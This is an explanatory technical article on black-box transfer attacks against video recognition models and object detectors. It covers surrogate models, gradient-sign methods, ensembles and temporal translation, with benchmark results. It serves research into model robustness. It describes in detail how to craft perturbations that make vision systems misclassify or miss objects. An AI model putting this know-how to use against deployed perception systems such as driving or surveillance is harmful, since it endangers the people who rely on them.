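# Black-box transfer attacks on video recognition and object detection models

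## How video and detection models work, and what a black-box attacker can use

A black-box transfer attack is a way to make a machine-learning model fail without access to its internals. The attacker uses a model they own (the surrogate model) to compute a small change to an ordinary image or video, then passes the altered file to a different model (the target model), hoping the change will cause an error there too. The change is called the perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues first described this weakness in image classifiers. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case, in which the classifier VGG-19 labels a photograph as a robin with 98.23% confidence. It then mislabels the photograph after a change that a person can't see, of at most 4 to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

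Much of the research deals with still images that carry a single label. Video recognition models name the action in a clip, and object detectors find and mark the things in a picture. Both work differently enough from image classifiers that results on classifiers do not automatically apply to them. They are also used in systems where a failure could matter. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists driving, robotics and surveillance among the uses of real-time detection.

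### Video recognition models

A video recognition model takes a short stack of frames and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, which comes from the training data. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Attack experiments often use two datasets, Kinetics-400 and UCF-101. According to *TACO* (2026), Kinetics-400 has about 240,000 training videos and 20,000 validation videos, which average about ten seconds and cover 400 categories of human action, while UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube videos in 101 categories.

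The running example is a clip of 16 colour frames, each 112 by 112 pixels. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) trained their network C3D on crops of this size in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*. With three colour values per pixel, the clip has 3 × 16 × 112 × 112 = 602,112 numbers, and an attacker may change every one of them slightly. That is four times as many numbers as in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers. At 30 frames per second, the clip lasts about half a second.

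C3D is a 3D convolutional network. A convolution slides a small block of weights over its input and records a weighted sum at each position. C3D's blocks measure 3 × 3 × 3, so each covers three neighbouring frames as well as a patch of pixels, and the output keeps a time axis. If the blocks covered only height and width, the first layer would turn a stack of 16 frames into one flat image with no time axis. C3D's later layers shorten that axis from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Tran and colleagues used UCF-101 to compare networks whose blocks spanned one, three, five or seven frames. The one-frame version did clearly worst and the three-frame version best.

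In *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018) ran two convolutional networks over the same clip at different frame rates. In their example of a 64-frame clip, the Slow pathway takes every sixteenth frame, or four frames, and has most of the capacity for recognising objects and scenery. The Fast pathway takes every second frame, or 32 frames, to capture motion. It has an eighth as many channels and uses about a fifth of the total computation. Connections at several depths feed the Fast features into the Slow pathway, and the classifier uses features from both. Half the frames of that clip reach neither pathway, so perturbing them has no effect, and an attacker who cannot inspect the target does not know which frames they are.

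Video transformers use self-attention instead of convolution. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, which cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. Self-attention then updates each vector with a weighted mix of the vectors, with weights that depend on their content. Eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels give 1,568 patches. Comparing a patch with all of them, itself included, and with one extra vector used for classification takes 1,569 comparisons. TimeSformer's divided attention needs only 206, because it compares a patch first with those at the same place in other frames and then with those in its own frame.

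The divided scheme was also the most accurate, at 78.0% on Kinetics-400 and 59.5% on Something-Something-V2, where temporal modelling matters much more. Bertasius and colleagues also tested a version without attention across time, which reached 76.9% on Kinetics-400 but only 36.6% on Something-Something-V2. So most Kinetics labels can be predicted from the appearance of the frames, and an attack that succeeds on Kinetics may disrupt appearance but reveal little about how the model handles motion.

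Systems seldom classify a whole video from one clip. Tran and colleagues averaged the predictions for ten randomly chosen clips, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues averaged over ten clips with three crops each, for 30 views in all. Suppose each of ten clips gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and an attacker lowers that probability to zero for one clip. The average is still 0.81, so the video keeps its label, and the attack succeeds only if the experiment scores clips rather than whole videos.

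Recent research often keeps a large pretrained encoder, or backbone, frozen and trains only a small classifier on top of it. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), *OmniStream* (2026) and *LeVJEPA* (2026) all report recognition tests of this kind. *OmniStream* uses a classifier with four transformer blocks and trains on 16 frames, one taken from every four. *LeVJEPA* uses a single attention block with a linear layer, and on Kinetics-400 only a linear layer. These setups are for testing encoders and don't show what companies deploy. But if a deployed system also puts a small classifier on a frozen, published encoder, an attacker can download everything except the classifier.

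### Object detectors

A detector returns a list whose length varies with the picture. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents each entry by a box's position, height and width, and a class label. Many detectors add a confidence score. The standard measure of overlap between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third.

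Two-stage detectors first propose regions, then classify them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design that later work most often uses as its example. A backbone turns the image into a grid of features. A small network slides over the grid and, at each position, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes ("anchors") for objectness, the probability that the box contains an object. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, or about 21,600 anchors. During training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a labelled box exceeds 0.7, and as background if its IoU is below 0.3 for all labelled boxes. At test time, a few hundred proposals go on to the second stage, which classifies each one and adjusts its box. Both stages use the same backbone features, so a perturbation that corrupts those features can disrupt both.

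One-stage detectors skip the proposal step. YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, so a single pass gives 98 boxes. The model also predicts a confidence for each box, which is trained to match the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the IoU between the predicted and true boxes. YOLO multiplies this confidence by the class probability to score each box, then discards boxes that score below a threshold.

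The remaining boxes usually include several around the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. To hide an object, an attacker therefore has to push all of its near-duplicate boxes below the score threshold together. If only the highest-scoring box falls below it, NMS keeps the next-highest one instead.

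Transformer detectors avoid the duplicates by design. DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), has a fixed number of learned slots called object queries, more than the number of objects in any normal picture. Each slot outputs either a class and a box or "no object". During training, an algorithm finds the best-matching one-to-one pairing between slots and labelled objects. Training then penalizes a second slot for predicting the same object, so DETR has no NMS step.

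The two lines have since converged. YOLO26, a 2026 family of one-stage detectors by Jocher and colleagues, has a head trained with one-to-one pairing that needs no NMS, and an optional denser head that uses it. Jocher and colleagues report that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that flood NMS with invented boxes to slow the system down, alongside the more familiar attacks that make objects vanish, invent objects or change their labels. A detector without NMS should be a poor target for the flooding attack.

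### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the clean input, y for the correct answer and f for the model. Training uses a loss J, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y, and adjusts the weights to make J small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make J large:

maximise J(f(x + δ), y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i.

δ is the perturbation, and the perturbation budget ε is the most that any single value may change. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 255. This objective is for an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer y′ and minimises J(f(x + δ), y′) instead. For a detector, J is the sum of the losses for class, objectness and box position, and the attacker can attack all of these losses or only one.

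How should one choose 602,112 changes at once? Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, also gives the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input: for each number in the clip, how fast J rises as that number rises. For small changes J goes up by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every entry moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step:

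x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

If three of the clip's values are 120, 64 and 200, with gradients of 0.03, −0.002 and 0.01, and ε is 8, the new values are 128, 56 and 208. The predicted rise in loss is 8 × (0.03 + 0.002 + 0.01) = 0.336. Each value changes by 8 regardless of the size of its gradient, which affects only the predicted rise in loss.

The same arithmetic shows why such small changes can work. Suppose the gradient's average size across the clip is one millionth. The predicted rise in the loss is then 8 × 602,112 × 0.000001, or about 4.8. Under the usual classification loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability), a rise of 4.8 divides that probability by more than a hundred. The straight-line estimate is reliable only close to x, so the true effect will differ.

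The iterative version (I-FGSM) deals with that by taking small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(g_t) ),

where g_t is the gradient at x_t, and "clip" pulls any value that has drifted more than ε from its original back to the limit. With α = 2, the three values above first become 122, 62 and 202. Suppose the second gradient has now turned positive. The next step gives 124, 64 and 204, and the middle value is back where it began. The single big step would have left it at 56, on the strength of a slope that no longer held.

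Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many such methods under the same settings: 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a step size of 1.6, and ten steps for untargeted attacks (300 for targeted ones). They computed the perturbations on a surrogate, the convolutional image classifier ResNet-50. Against ResNet-50 itself, FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of images and I-FGSM on 99.6%. But FGSM did better against other models. It succeeded on 54.6% of images against VGG-16, also convolutional, compared with 36.5% for I-FGSM, and on 11.9% against ViT, an image transformer, compared with 7.5%. The method that does best on the surrogate can therefore transfer worse, presumably because the extra steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of that model.

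Momentum (MI-FGSM) is a popular fix. The attacker keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same total size, and steps along the sign of the sum. In the same comparison, momentum kept the success rate at 99.9% on ResNet-50 and raised it to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on ViT. These figures all come from still images and may not hold for video clips.

### What the attacker may know

Everything so far assumed a gradient, and the target's own gradient requires the target's weights. An attacker may have a good deal less.

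| What the attacker has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Exact gradients of the target; no surrogate needed |
| The weights of the backbone only | Gradients through most of the target |
| The architecture or the training data | Training a surrogate that resembles the target |
| The label set | A surrogate with matching classes; a choice of wrong answer to aim for |
| Confidence scores | A signal after every small change, even while the answer stays the same |
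| The decision alone | A signal only when the answer changes |
| Nothing | One perturbation, made elsewhere, with no feedback |

These can combine, so an attacker may know the label set and see the scores, or know the backbone and see no output. Even a detector's decision alone is fairly informative, since it includes box positions.

An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the model, grey-box if the attacker has partial knowledge of it, and black-box otherwise, but researchers define these terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one with no knowledge of the target, yet they let that attacker send inputs and see the resulting boxes and confidence scores. They class transfer to a detector with a different backbone as grey-box and transfer to a different detection algorithm as black-box. The term "black-box" in a paper's title is therefore not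 enough to tell what the attacker could see.

In this literature, a transfer attack is one in which the attacker computes the perturbation entirely on surrogates and sends the target nothing until the final attempt. The target's operator therefore gets no warning, and the attacker can't use the target's answers to improve the perturbation. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered inputs to the target and uses its answers to improve the perturbation. Testing each number in the example clip separately would take 602,112 queries for one estimate of the gradient, so the attacker needs a more efficient method. Nguyen and colleagues add that every query risks discovery. A combined attack uses both surrogates and queries, for instance by refining a surrogate-made perturbation with queries or by using the surrogate's gradient to choose which changes to try. For judging the threat, combined attacks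 belong with query attacks because they fail against a system that gives no answers.

### How experimenters keep score

For classifiers, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal. Any wrong label counts as a success in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose. The rate also depends on which inputs are counted. The divided-attention TimeSformer classified 78.0% of Kinetics-400 videos correctly, so an untargeted attack that changed nothing would score 22% if every wrong answer counted as a success. Many studies avoid this by attacking only inputs that the target model first classifies correctly, but not all do, and the difference can be as large as the effect being studied.

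Query count is the number of times the attacker queries the target model. Nguyen and colleagues cite counts of 50 to 100 for two attacks on detectors and more than 600 for a third, but some of those queries return gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot obtain. Average counts are also lower when they include only successful attacks and leave out attempts that ran out of queries.

The standard measure for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). An evaluator ranks all detections of a class by confidence and counts each as correct if its IoU with a labelled object reaches a threshold. The evaluator then goes down the ranking and plots precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found so far). The area under that curve is the average precision for the class. The mAP is the mean over all classes and, in many benchmarks, over several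 IoU thresholds. Scores depend heavily on the benchmark, so a lower score on a different benchmark doesn't necessarily mean a worse detector. Redmon and colleagues reported 63.4% for YOLO in 2015, on a dataset with 20 classes and one lenient threshold, while the largest YOLO26 model scores 57.5% on COCO, a harder dataset that includes stricter thresholds in the average.

No formula converts a drop in mAP into a success rate. Suppose an attack makes a detector miss half of all objects, and mAP falls from 50 to about 25. The detector may have missed every object in half the images and worked normally on the others, or it may have missed half the objects in every image. If success means that no box survives, as in one of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues review, the success rate is 50% in the first case and zero in the second. If one missed object is enough, the rates are 50% and 100%.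 Invented objects cause the reverse problem. False boxes with low confidence fall at the bottom of the ranking, so a large number of them can leave mAP almost unchanged even though every image now contains errors.

Two studies that both report mAP may not be comparable either. Nguyen and colleagues point out that published attacks differ in the detectors used, the classes attacked, the number of queries allowed, and whether they use a full dataset or a subset. A ranking of attacks is reliable only when one team has run them all under the same conditions.

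## Why a perturbation made on one model can fool another

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to craft a perturbation meant to fool the target. It works if the perturbation raises the target's loss as well as the surrogate's. A first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear near the clean input, shows how closely the two models have to agree. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) derives this result for several kinds of perturbation limit, including the per-value limit ε.

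### How much agreement an attack needs

Write ĝ for the surrogate's gradient and g for the target's. A one-step attack on the surrogate sets δᵢ = ε · sign(ĝᵢ), so the target's loss changes by about

ΔJ ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ = ε · Σ gᵢ · sign(ĝᵢ).

Each entry adds |gᵢ| to the sum if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts |gᵢ| if they don't. With the target's own gradient, every sign would agree and the gain would be ε · Σ|gᵢ|, the largest possible within the budget under this approximation. The sizes of the surrogate's entries don't affect the gain.

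For the example clip of 602,112 numbers, with ε = 8, suppose every entry of the target's gradient is one millionth in size. The white-box gain is about 4.8, as before. If the surrogate's signs agree with the target's on 55% of entries, about 331,000 entries push the loss up and 271,000 push it down. The difference is a tenth of all entries, so the loss rises by about 0.48.

Random signs would do far worse. Their effects cancel on average, with a standard deviation of 8 × √602,112 × 0.000001, or about 0.0062. The surrogate's gain of 0.48 is about 78 times as large. In general the ratio is (2p − 1)√n, where p is the share of signs that agree and n is the number of entries, so the same p above one half gives a larger advantage in a larger input. A surrogate that is wrong about nearly half the entries can therefore still be useful, while random noise of the same strength usually does nothing.

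A gain of 0.48 divides the correct class's probability by 1.6, so a clip that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.56 and keeps its label. The white-box attack would take it below 0.01. Doubling ε to 16 doubles the transferred gain to 0.96 and lowers the probability to 0.34, where another class may win. Raising the agreement from 55% to 60% would have the same effect. A larger budget can therefore make up for a poor surrogate, so success rates measured at different budgets are weak evidence of which surrogate was better.

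When the limit is on the perturbation's overall length rather than on each value, Demontis and colleagues show that the transferred gain divided by the white-box gain equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, called the gradient alignment. The size of the target's gradient also matters, because it sets the maximum white-box gain. Their third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would vary with retraining on different samples of the same kind of data. This matters because an attack tuned to a quirk of one training run is unlikely to work on another model.

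Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9 and on Android malware, with separate training samples for surrogates and targets. Alignment correlated with how much of the white-box damage carried over. Surrogates with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, transferred better on average, even when they had only a fifth of the training data. But the models were small by current standards, and the digit networks had only two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) supports the point about gradient size with larger image classifiers (ResNet, VGG-16 and Inception-v3). Adversarial examples with a larger gradient on the target tended to transfer better, whichever of the nine attack methods produced them.

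An attacker without the target's weights can't measure alignment. For video models and detectors, researchers have studied related clues, such as whether two models rely on the same frames, whether image and video models compute similar features, and which regions of a picture a detector uses.

### Where the simple account fails

The entries of a real gradient differ in size, so it matters which signs the surrogate gets right. Suppose a tenth of the entries make up half of the gradient's total absolute value, and the surrogate gets 80% of those signs right but only 50% of the rest. Overall agreement is 53%, which would give 6% of the white-box gain if all entries were the same size, but here it gives 30%. If the surrogate were instead right mainly on small entries, the gain would be lower than the overall agreement suggests.

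*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) shows how much the largest gradient entries matter. A one-step attack given the correct signs for only the largest 30% of entries, and random signs for the rest, still succeeded on about 70% of previously correctly classified images in each of three datasets. Gradients may be especially uneven in models trained to resist attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that these models' gradients cluster much more tightly around zero than those of ordinary classifiers, which suggests that the models effectively ignore many pixels.

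The ratio of 78 also assumes that the random signs are independent. They are if an attacker draws each one separately, but an unrelated network's gradient probably has runs of equal signs across neighbouring pixels and frames. If signs came in blocks of 100, the standard deviation would be ten times as large and the ratio would fall to about 8, while the expected gain would stay at 10%. So the ratio of 78 is evidence that 55% agreement beats random noise, but it doesn't measure how surprising 55% would be between two real models.

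The straight-line assumption is harder to defend, because successful attacks often move far enough for the gradient to change. I-FGSM recomputes the surrogate's gradient at every step, but the target's gradient may change differently. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) compared the two gradients on tens of surrogate-target pairs and found that they could grow less and less alike after the first few steps. That would help explain why I-FGSM transferred worse than a single step in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

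*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) gives an upper bound on transfer that depends on curvature as well as on gradient size and alignment. Curvature enters through a term βε², where β limits how quickly the gradient can change and ε is the overall length of the perturbation. Doubling ε quadruples this term but only doubles the linear terms. The bound holds only for small ε, so it does not cover the larger budgets common in experiments.

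Some models have no useful gradient. Demontis and colleagues found that perturbations made on other models could fool random forests, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests. One tree labelled an image as an 8 if a particular pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, enough to change the tree's answer. The first-order formula does not describe such a jump in the output, but a slight change in the right direction still caused one.

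### Ways to reduce overfitting to the surrogate

Most methods for improving transfer are designed to keep the part of the surrogate's gradient that other models share and average out the rest. Momentum does this by keeping a running sum of gradients across steps, so that directions that recur build up and directions that keep reversing cancel out. Other methods average the gradients at several points near the current example.

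With random resizing, the attacker shrinks or enlarges the image by a random amount, pads it to the surrogate's input size, and then computes the gradient. Because the size differs at each step, the attack can't depend on exactly how the surrogate's filters line up with the pixels. With the translation method, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so the attacker blurs a single gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which has approximately the same effect.

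An ensemble combines the probabilities, raw class scores or losses of several surrogates. In the equal-entry example, suppose three surrogates each agree with the target on 55% of signs and make independent errors. A majority vote would agree with the target on 57.5% of signs, which would raise the gain from 10% to 15% of the white-box maximum. Real surrogates often share training data and design, so their errors overlap and the improvement should be smaller.

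Attacks that use feature losses target the surrogate's intermediate layers instead of its final output. One approach pushes the features of the altered image as far as possible from those of the clean one. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) masks random parts of the image several times, averages the gradients to find features that consistently matter, and then suppresses those features. These attacks should transfer if models that differ in their last layers still compute similar features earlier on.

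An attacker can also change the surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) fine-tuned a surrogate to match the predictions of a second model, and the loss surface around the resulting perturbations became noticeably flatter. Flatness helps because a small mismatch between surrogate and target, which can make an attack fail at a sharp peak in the loss, weakens it only slightly at a flat one.

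The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also covers these methods, under the same settings as FGSM and momentum. The figures below are untargeted success rates in per cent against VGG-16 and two transformers, ViT and Swin. The surrogate is ResNet-50 except in the ensemble row.

| Method | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Random resizing and padding | 71.0 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
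| Translation | 57.9 | 15.3 | 19.0 |
| Feature loss (FIA) | 71.2 | 12.6 | 33.1 |
| Later feature loss (BFA) | 94.1 | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| Search for flat peaks (MEF) | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| Random transformations and perturbations combined (OPS) | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| Plain ensemble of four convolutional networks | a surrogate | 32.2 | 65.3 |

Resizing helped against all three targets. Translation made no difference on VGG-16 and did worse than momentum alone on Swin, although it did better against some defended models. FIA improved the attack on VGG-16 but slightly weakened it on ViT. A method can evidently remove one kind of overfitting and leave another, so testing it against a single target is a poor way to judge it.

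The strongest method with one surrogate beat the plain ensemble of four by a wide margin on both transformers. Ensembles can still be useful because an attacker can combine them with the other techniques, which is why Wang and colleagues advise against ranking methods across categories. They also conclude that equal weighting is worse than adjusting each surrogate's weight during the attack, but their numbers hardly support this. The plain ensemble averaged 66.8% over 13 models, while four adaptive methods averaged between 59.7% and 67.1%, and all these averages include the surrogates themselves. The best ensemble method, which averaged 74.1%, draws many variants of one surrogate from a probability distribution over its parameters.

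Several newer gradient-based methods in the benchmark failed to beat an older one, variance tuning, which suggests that their inventors compared them with weak baselines. Wang and colleagues point out two other sources of error. Many strong attacks compute gradients on numerous copies of each image, but papers often don't report the extra computation. Some studies also test perturbations as unrounded numbers in memory, but an attacker has to send an image file with whole-number pixel values.

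Transfer is much harder when the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model predicts any wrong class, but a targeted attack needs a perturbation that leads both the surrogate and the target model to the chosen one. Among the targeted attacks in the benchmark, a plain ensemble succeeded on at most 0.9% of images against each of the four transformers, even with 300 steps. The best method, which learns a combination of image transformations during the attack, reached 41.5% on ViT and 84.3% on Swin with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

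### Which surrogates transfer to which targets

The benchmark varies the attack and mostly holds the surrogate fixed. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, did the opposite on a large scale. The deepfake detectors in this study are image classifiers that label a face image as real or fake rather than locating objects, so the results apply to object detectors and video models only by analogy.

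Mamede and colleagues trained 60 such classifiers, one for every combination of six backbones (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (general images or face recognition) and five sets of fake images. Each served as both surrogate and target, which gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs. The attacker tried to make 2,000 fake images pass as real, with ε = 8. The success rate covers only the fakes that the target had detected before the attack.

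Every surrogate was attacked with both AutoAttack, a standard suite of several methods, and CW-EOT. CW-EOT averages its loss over slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image, and pushes the model's output past the decision threshold by a set margin. Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images against the surrogate itself. Against other models, the average success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. The random copies and the extra margin may each have helped CW-EOT, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

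Models with the same backbone may also share other properties, so Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that matched in those properties. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rises when the surrogate and target share a given property.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Fake images used for training | 3.19 | 19.03 |
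| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight increases were statistically significant, but their order by size depends on the attack. The backbone is the best predictor of a good surrogate for AutoAttack, while pretraining is the best for CW-EOT, with the training images close behind. No single ranking of the models by similarity would therefore predict both sets of results. Pretraining had an effect even though later training adjusted every layer, including the backbone, so some of the original weakness apparently survived.

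Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients, so their study doesn't show that better alignment caused the better transfer. They also trained each combination only once, so it's unclear how much two runs of the same design would differ. However, the main pattern held when they dropped any one backbone or training set from the analysis.

The low averages can make a target seem safer than it is. If nine surrogates each succeed on 2% of images and a tenth succeeds on 60%, the average is only 7.8%, but an attacker who correctly guesses the target's backbone may pick the tenth. Even when no surrogate does well overall, different ones may succeed on different images. To measure this, Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any attack from any eligible surrogate fooled the target. The rate was 96.37% when all the other classifiers were eligible, and still 64.48% after they excluded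 surrogates with the target's backbone and those whose training data contained all of the target's fake images.

This last figure overstates what one blind attempt would achieve. The stricter test still leaves 30 to 40 surrogates per target, each with two attacks, and counts only the best result for each image. An attacker who can't see the target's outputs wouldn't know which result was best. A large pool also makes weak attacks look strong. If 30 independent attempts each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. The remaining surrogates could also share the target's pretraining, the most important property for CW-EOT. The risk from an informed attacker with one attempt probably lies between the average and the best-of-pool rate.

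### Putting a number on the risk

An operator testing a model before release can't try every surrogate that an attacker might use. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes testing with a small set of surrogates chosen to vary in their similarity to the target. Similarity is measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The operator feeds the same inputs to two networks and records, for each network, which inputs produce similar internal activations. CKA scores the match between the two records from 0 to 1.

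Their procedure requires at least three surrogates, including at least one with a CKA of about 0.55 or more and one with about 0.35 or less, and they suggest using five or more. The thresholds are based on an earlier study, in which most convolutional networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another. The similar surrogates are meant to reveal weaknesses that the target shares with closely related models, and the dissimilar ones are meant to reveal weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

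This is a sensible precaution against testing with one unlucky choice, but it is an incomplete measurement of risk. Cox and Bunzel report no experiment and don't specify the regression that they say will turn the results into a risk estimate. The deepfake results add to the doubt, because the properties that best predicted transfer changed with the attack, while a pair's CKA score is the same for every attack. An operator holds the target's weights, so they could also measure gradient alignment directly. Demontis and colleagues note that this is fast and requires no simulated attack, but it has the weaknesses of the first-order account.

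Even with a well-chosen set of surrogates, the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose attacks made on three surrogates fool the target on 5%, 10% and 50% of images. The average is about 22%. An attacker who knows which surrogate is best succeeds on 50% of images, and one who can try all three on each image succeeds on between 50% and 65%, depending on how much the successes overlap. To report a single risk figure, the operator has to assume how much the attacker knows about the model and how many attempts they get.

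## Transfer experiments between video recognition models

In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed that perturbations transfer badly between video models because the models can recognise the same action from different moments in a clip. If the surrogate identifies a dive from the run-up and the target identifies it from the splash, the surrogate's gradient may be a poor guide to the frames that matter most to the target. They built an attack to get around this mismatch, and describe their work as the first on transfer attacks against video recognition.

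### Do video models rely on the same frames?

Wei and colleagues compared six convolutional models, combining each of three architectures with two backbones, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101. The architectures were SlowFast, the non-local network (NL) and the Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN). NL adds blocks that compare each position in the clip with all the others, and TPN combines features from several depths to handle actions at different speeds.

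They scored the importance of every frame in 400 Kinetics-400 clips in three ways. Zero-padding replaces a frame with zeros and records how much the loss rises. Mean-padding does the same with the average of the two neighbouring frames. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layers to make a heat map, and the map's average over a frame is that frame's score. For each pair of models they then ranked the frames and computed Spearman's rank correlation,

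ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (T(T² − 1)),

where T is the number of frames and dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of frame j. Suppose one model ranks four frames 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Each difference is 1 in size, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones average about 0.

The published version of the study by Wei and colleagues gives the correlations for every pair:

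| Importance measure | Same architecture, different backbone | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-padding | 0.19 to 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Mean-padding | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 to 0.74 | −0.02 to 0.24 |

The correlations between architectures are low on all three measures, as Wei and colleagues expected. But mean-padding replaces a frame with the average of its neighbours, which hardly changes a slow-moving clip, so many of the loss differences must be tiny and their ranking may be mostly noise. That would explain why the correlation is low even between two versions of the same architecture under mean-padding. Which architectures are most alike also depends on the measure. NL is closer to SlowFast than to TPN under zero-padding, but closer to TPN under Grad-CAM. Wei and colleagues did not check whether pairs with higher correlations also had better transfer,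 so the table makes their explanation plausible but does not establish it.

### Temporal translation

The attack averages the surrogate's gradient over copies of the clip that start a little earlier or later. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Shift the current clip by i frames, for every i from −L to L. The clip is treated as a loop, so frames pushed off one end come back at the other. With 16 frames and a shift of 2, frame 1 moves to position 3, and frames 15 and 16 move to positions 1 and 2.
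2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss for each shifted copy.
3. Shift each gradient back by the same number of frames, so that the values for frame 1 line up with frame 1 again.
4. Add the gradients with weights that sum to one, and use the result in place of the ordinary gradient.

In symbols,

g = Σ ωᵢ · TR₋ᵢ( ∇J( f(TRᵢ(x + δ)), y ) ), summed over i = −L, …, L,

where TRᵢ shifts by i frames and ωᵢ is the weight. Wei and colleagues used L = 7 and Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of L/3. The unshifted clip then gets about 17% of the weight, shifts of up to three frames get 87% between them (including the unshifted clip), and a shift of seven frames gets only 0.2% in each direction. A step needs 15 gradients instead of one.

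Each input clip had 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, made by keeping every other frame from 64 consecutive frames of a video. The test set contained one clip per class that all the models classified correctly, for a total of 400 clips from Kinetics-400 and 101 from UCF-101. The three models with ResNet-101 backbones served as surrogates, and the attacks were untargeted with ε = 16. Iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6.

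Temporal translation succeeded on 61.56% of clips on average on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101. These figures presumably come from the one-step version, which did better than the ten-step version in most comparisons. Wei and colleagues also added temporal translation to other attacks, with these average success rates in per cent:

| Attack | UCF-101 alone | UCF-101 with temporal translation | Kinetics-400 alone | Kinetics-400 with temporal translation |
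|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, ten steps | 33.58 | 44.80 | 40.60 | 63.50 |
| Spatial translation, one step | 45.96 | 52.48 | 54.38 | 63.22 |
| Attention-based attack, ten steps | 9.98 | 12.87 | 8.52 | 10.58 |

The gain over momentum on Kinetics-400 is 22.9 points, but momentum is a weak baseline here. Spatial translation, which needs only one gradient, reached 54.38%, and adding the temporal version gained another 8.8 points. The attention-based attack, which tries to disrupt the regions a model attends to, performed poorly. Wei and colleagues attribute this to video models attending to different things.

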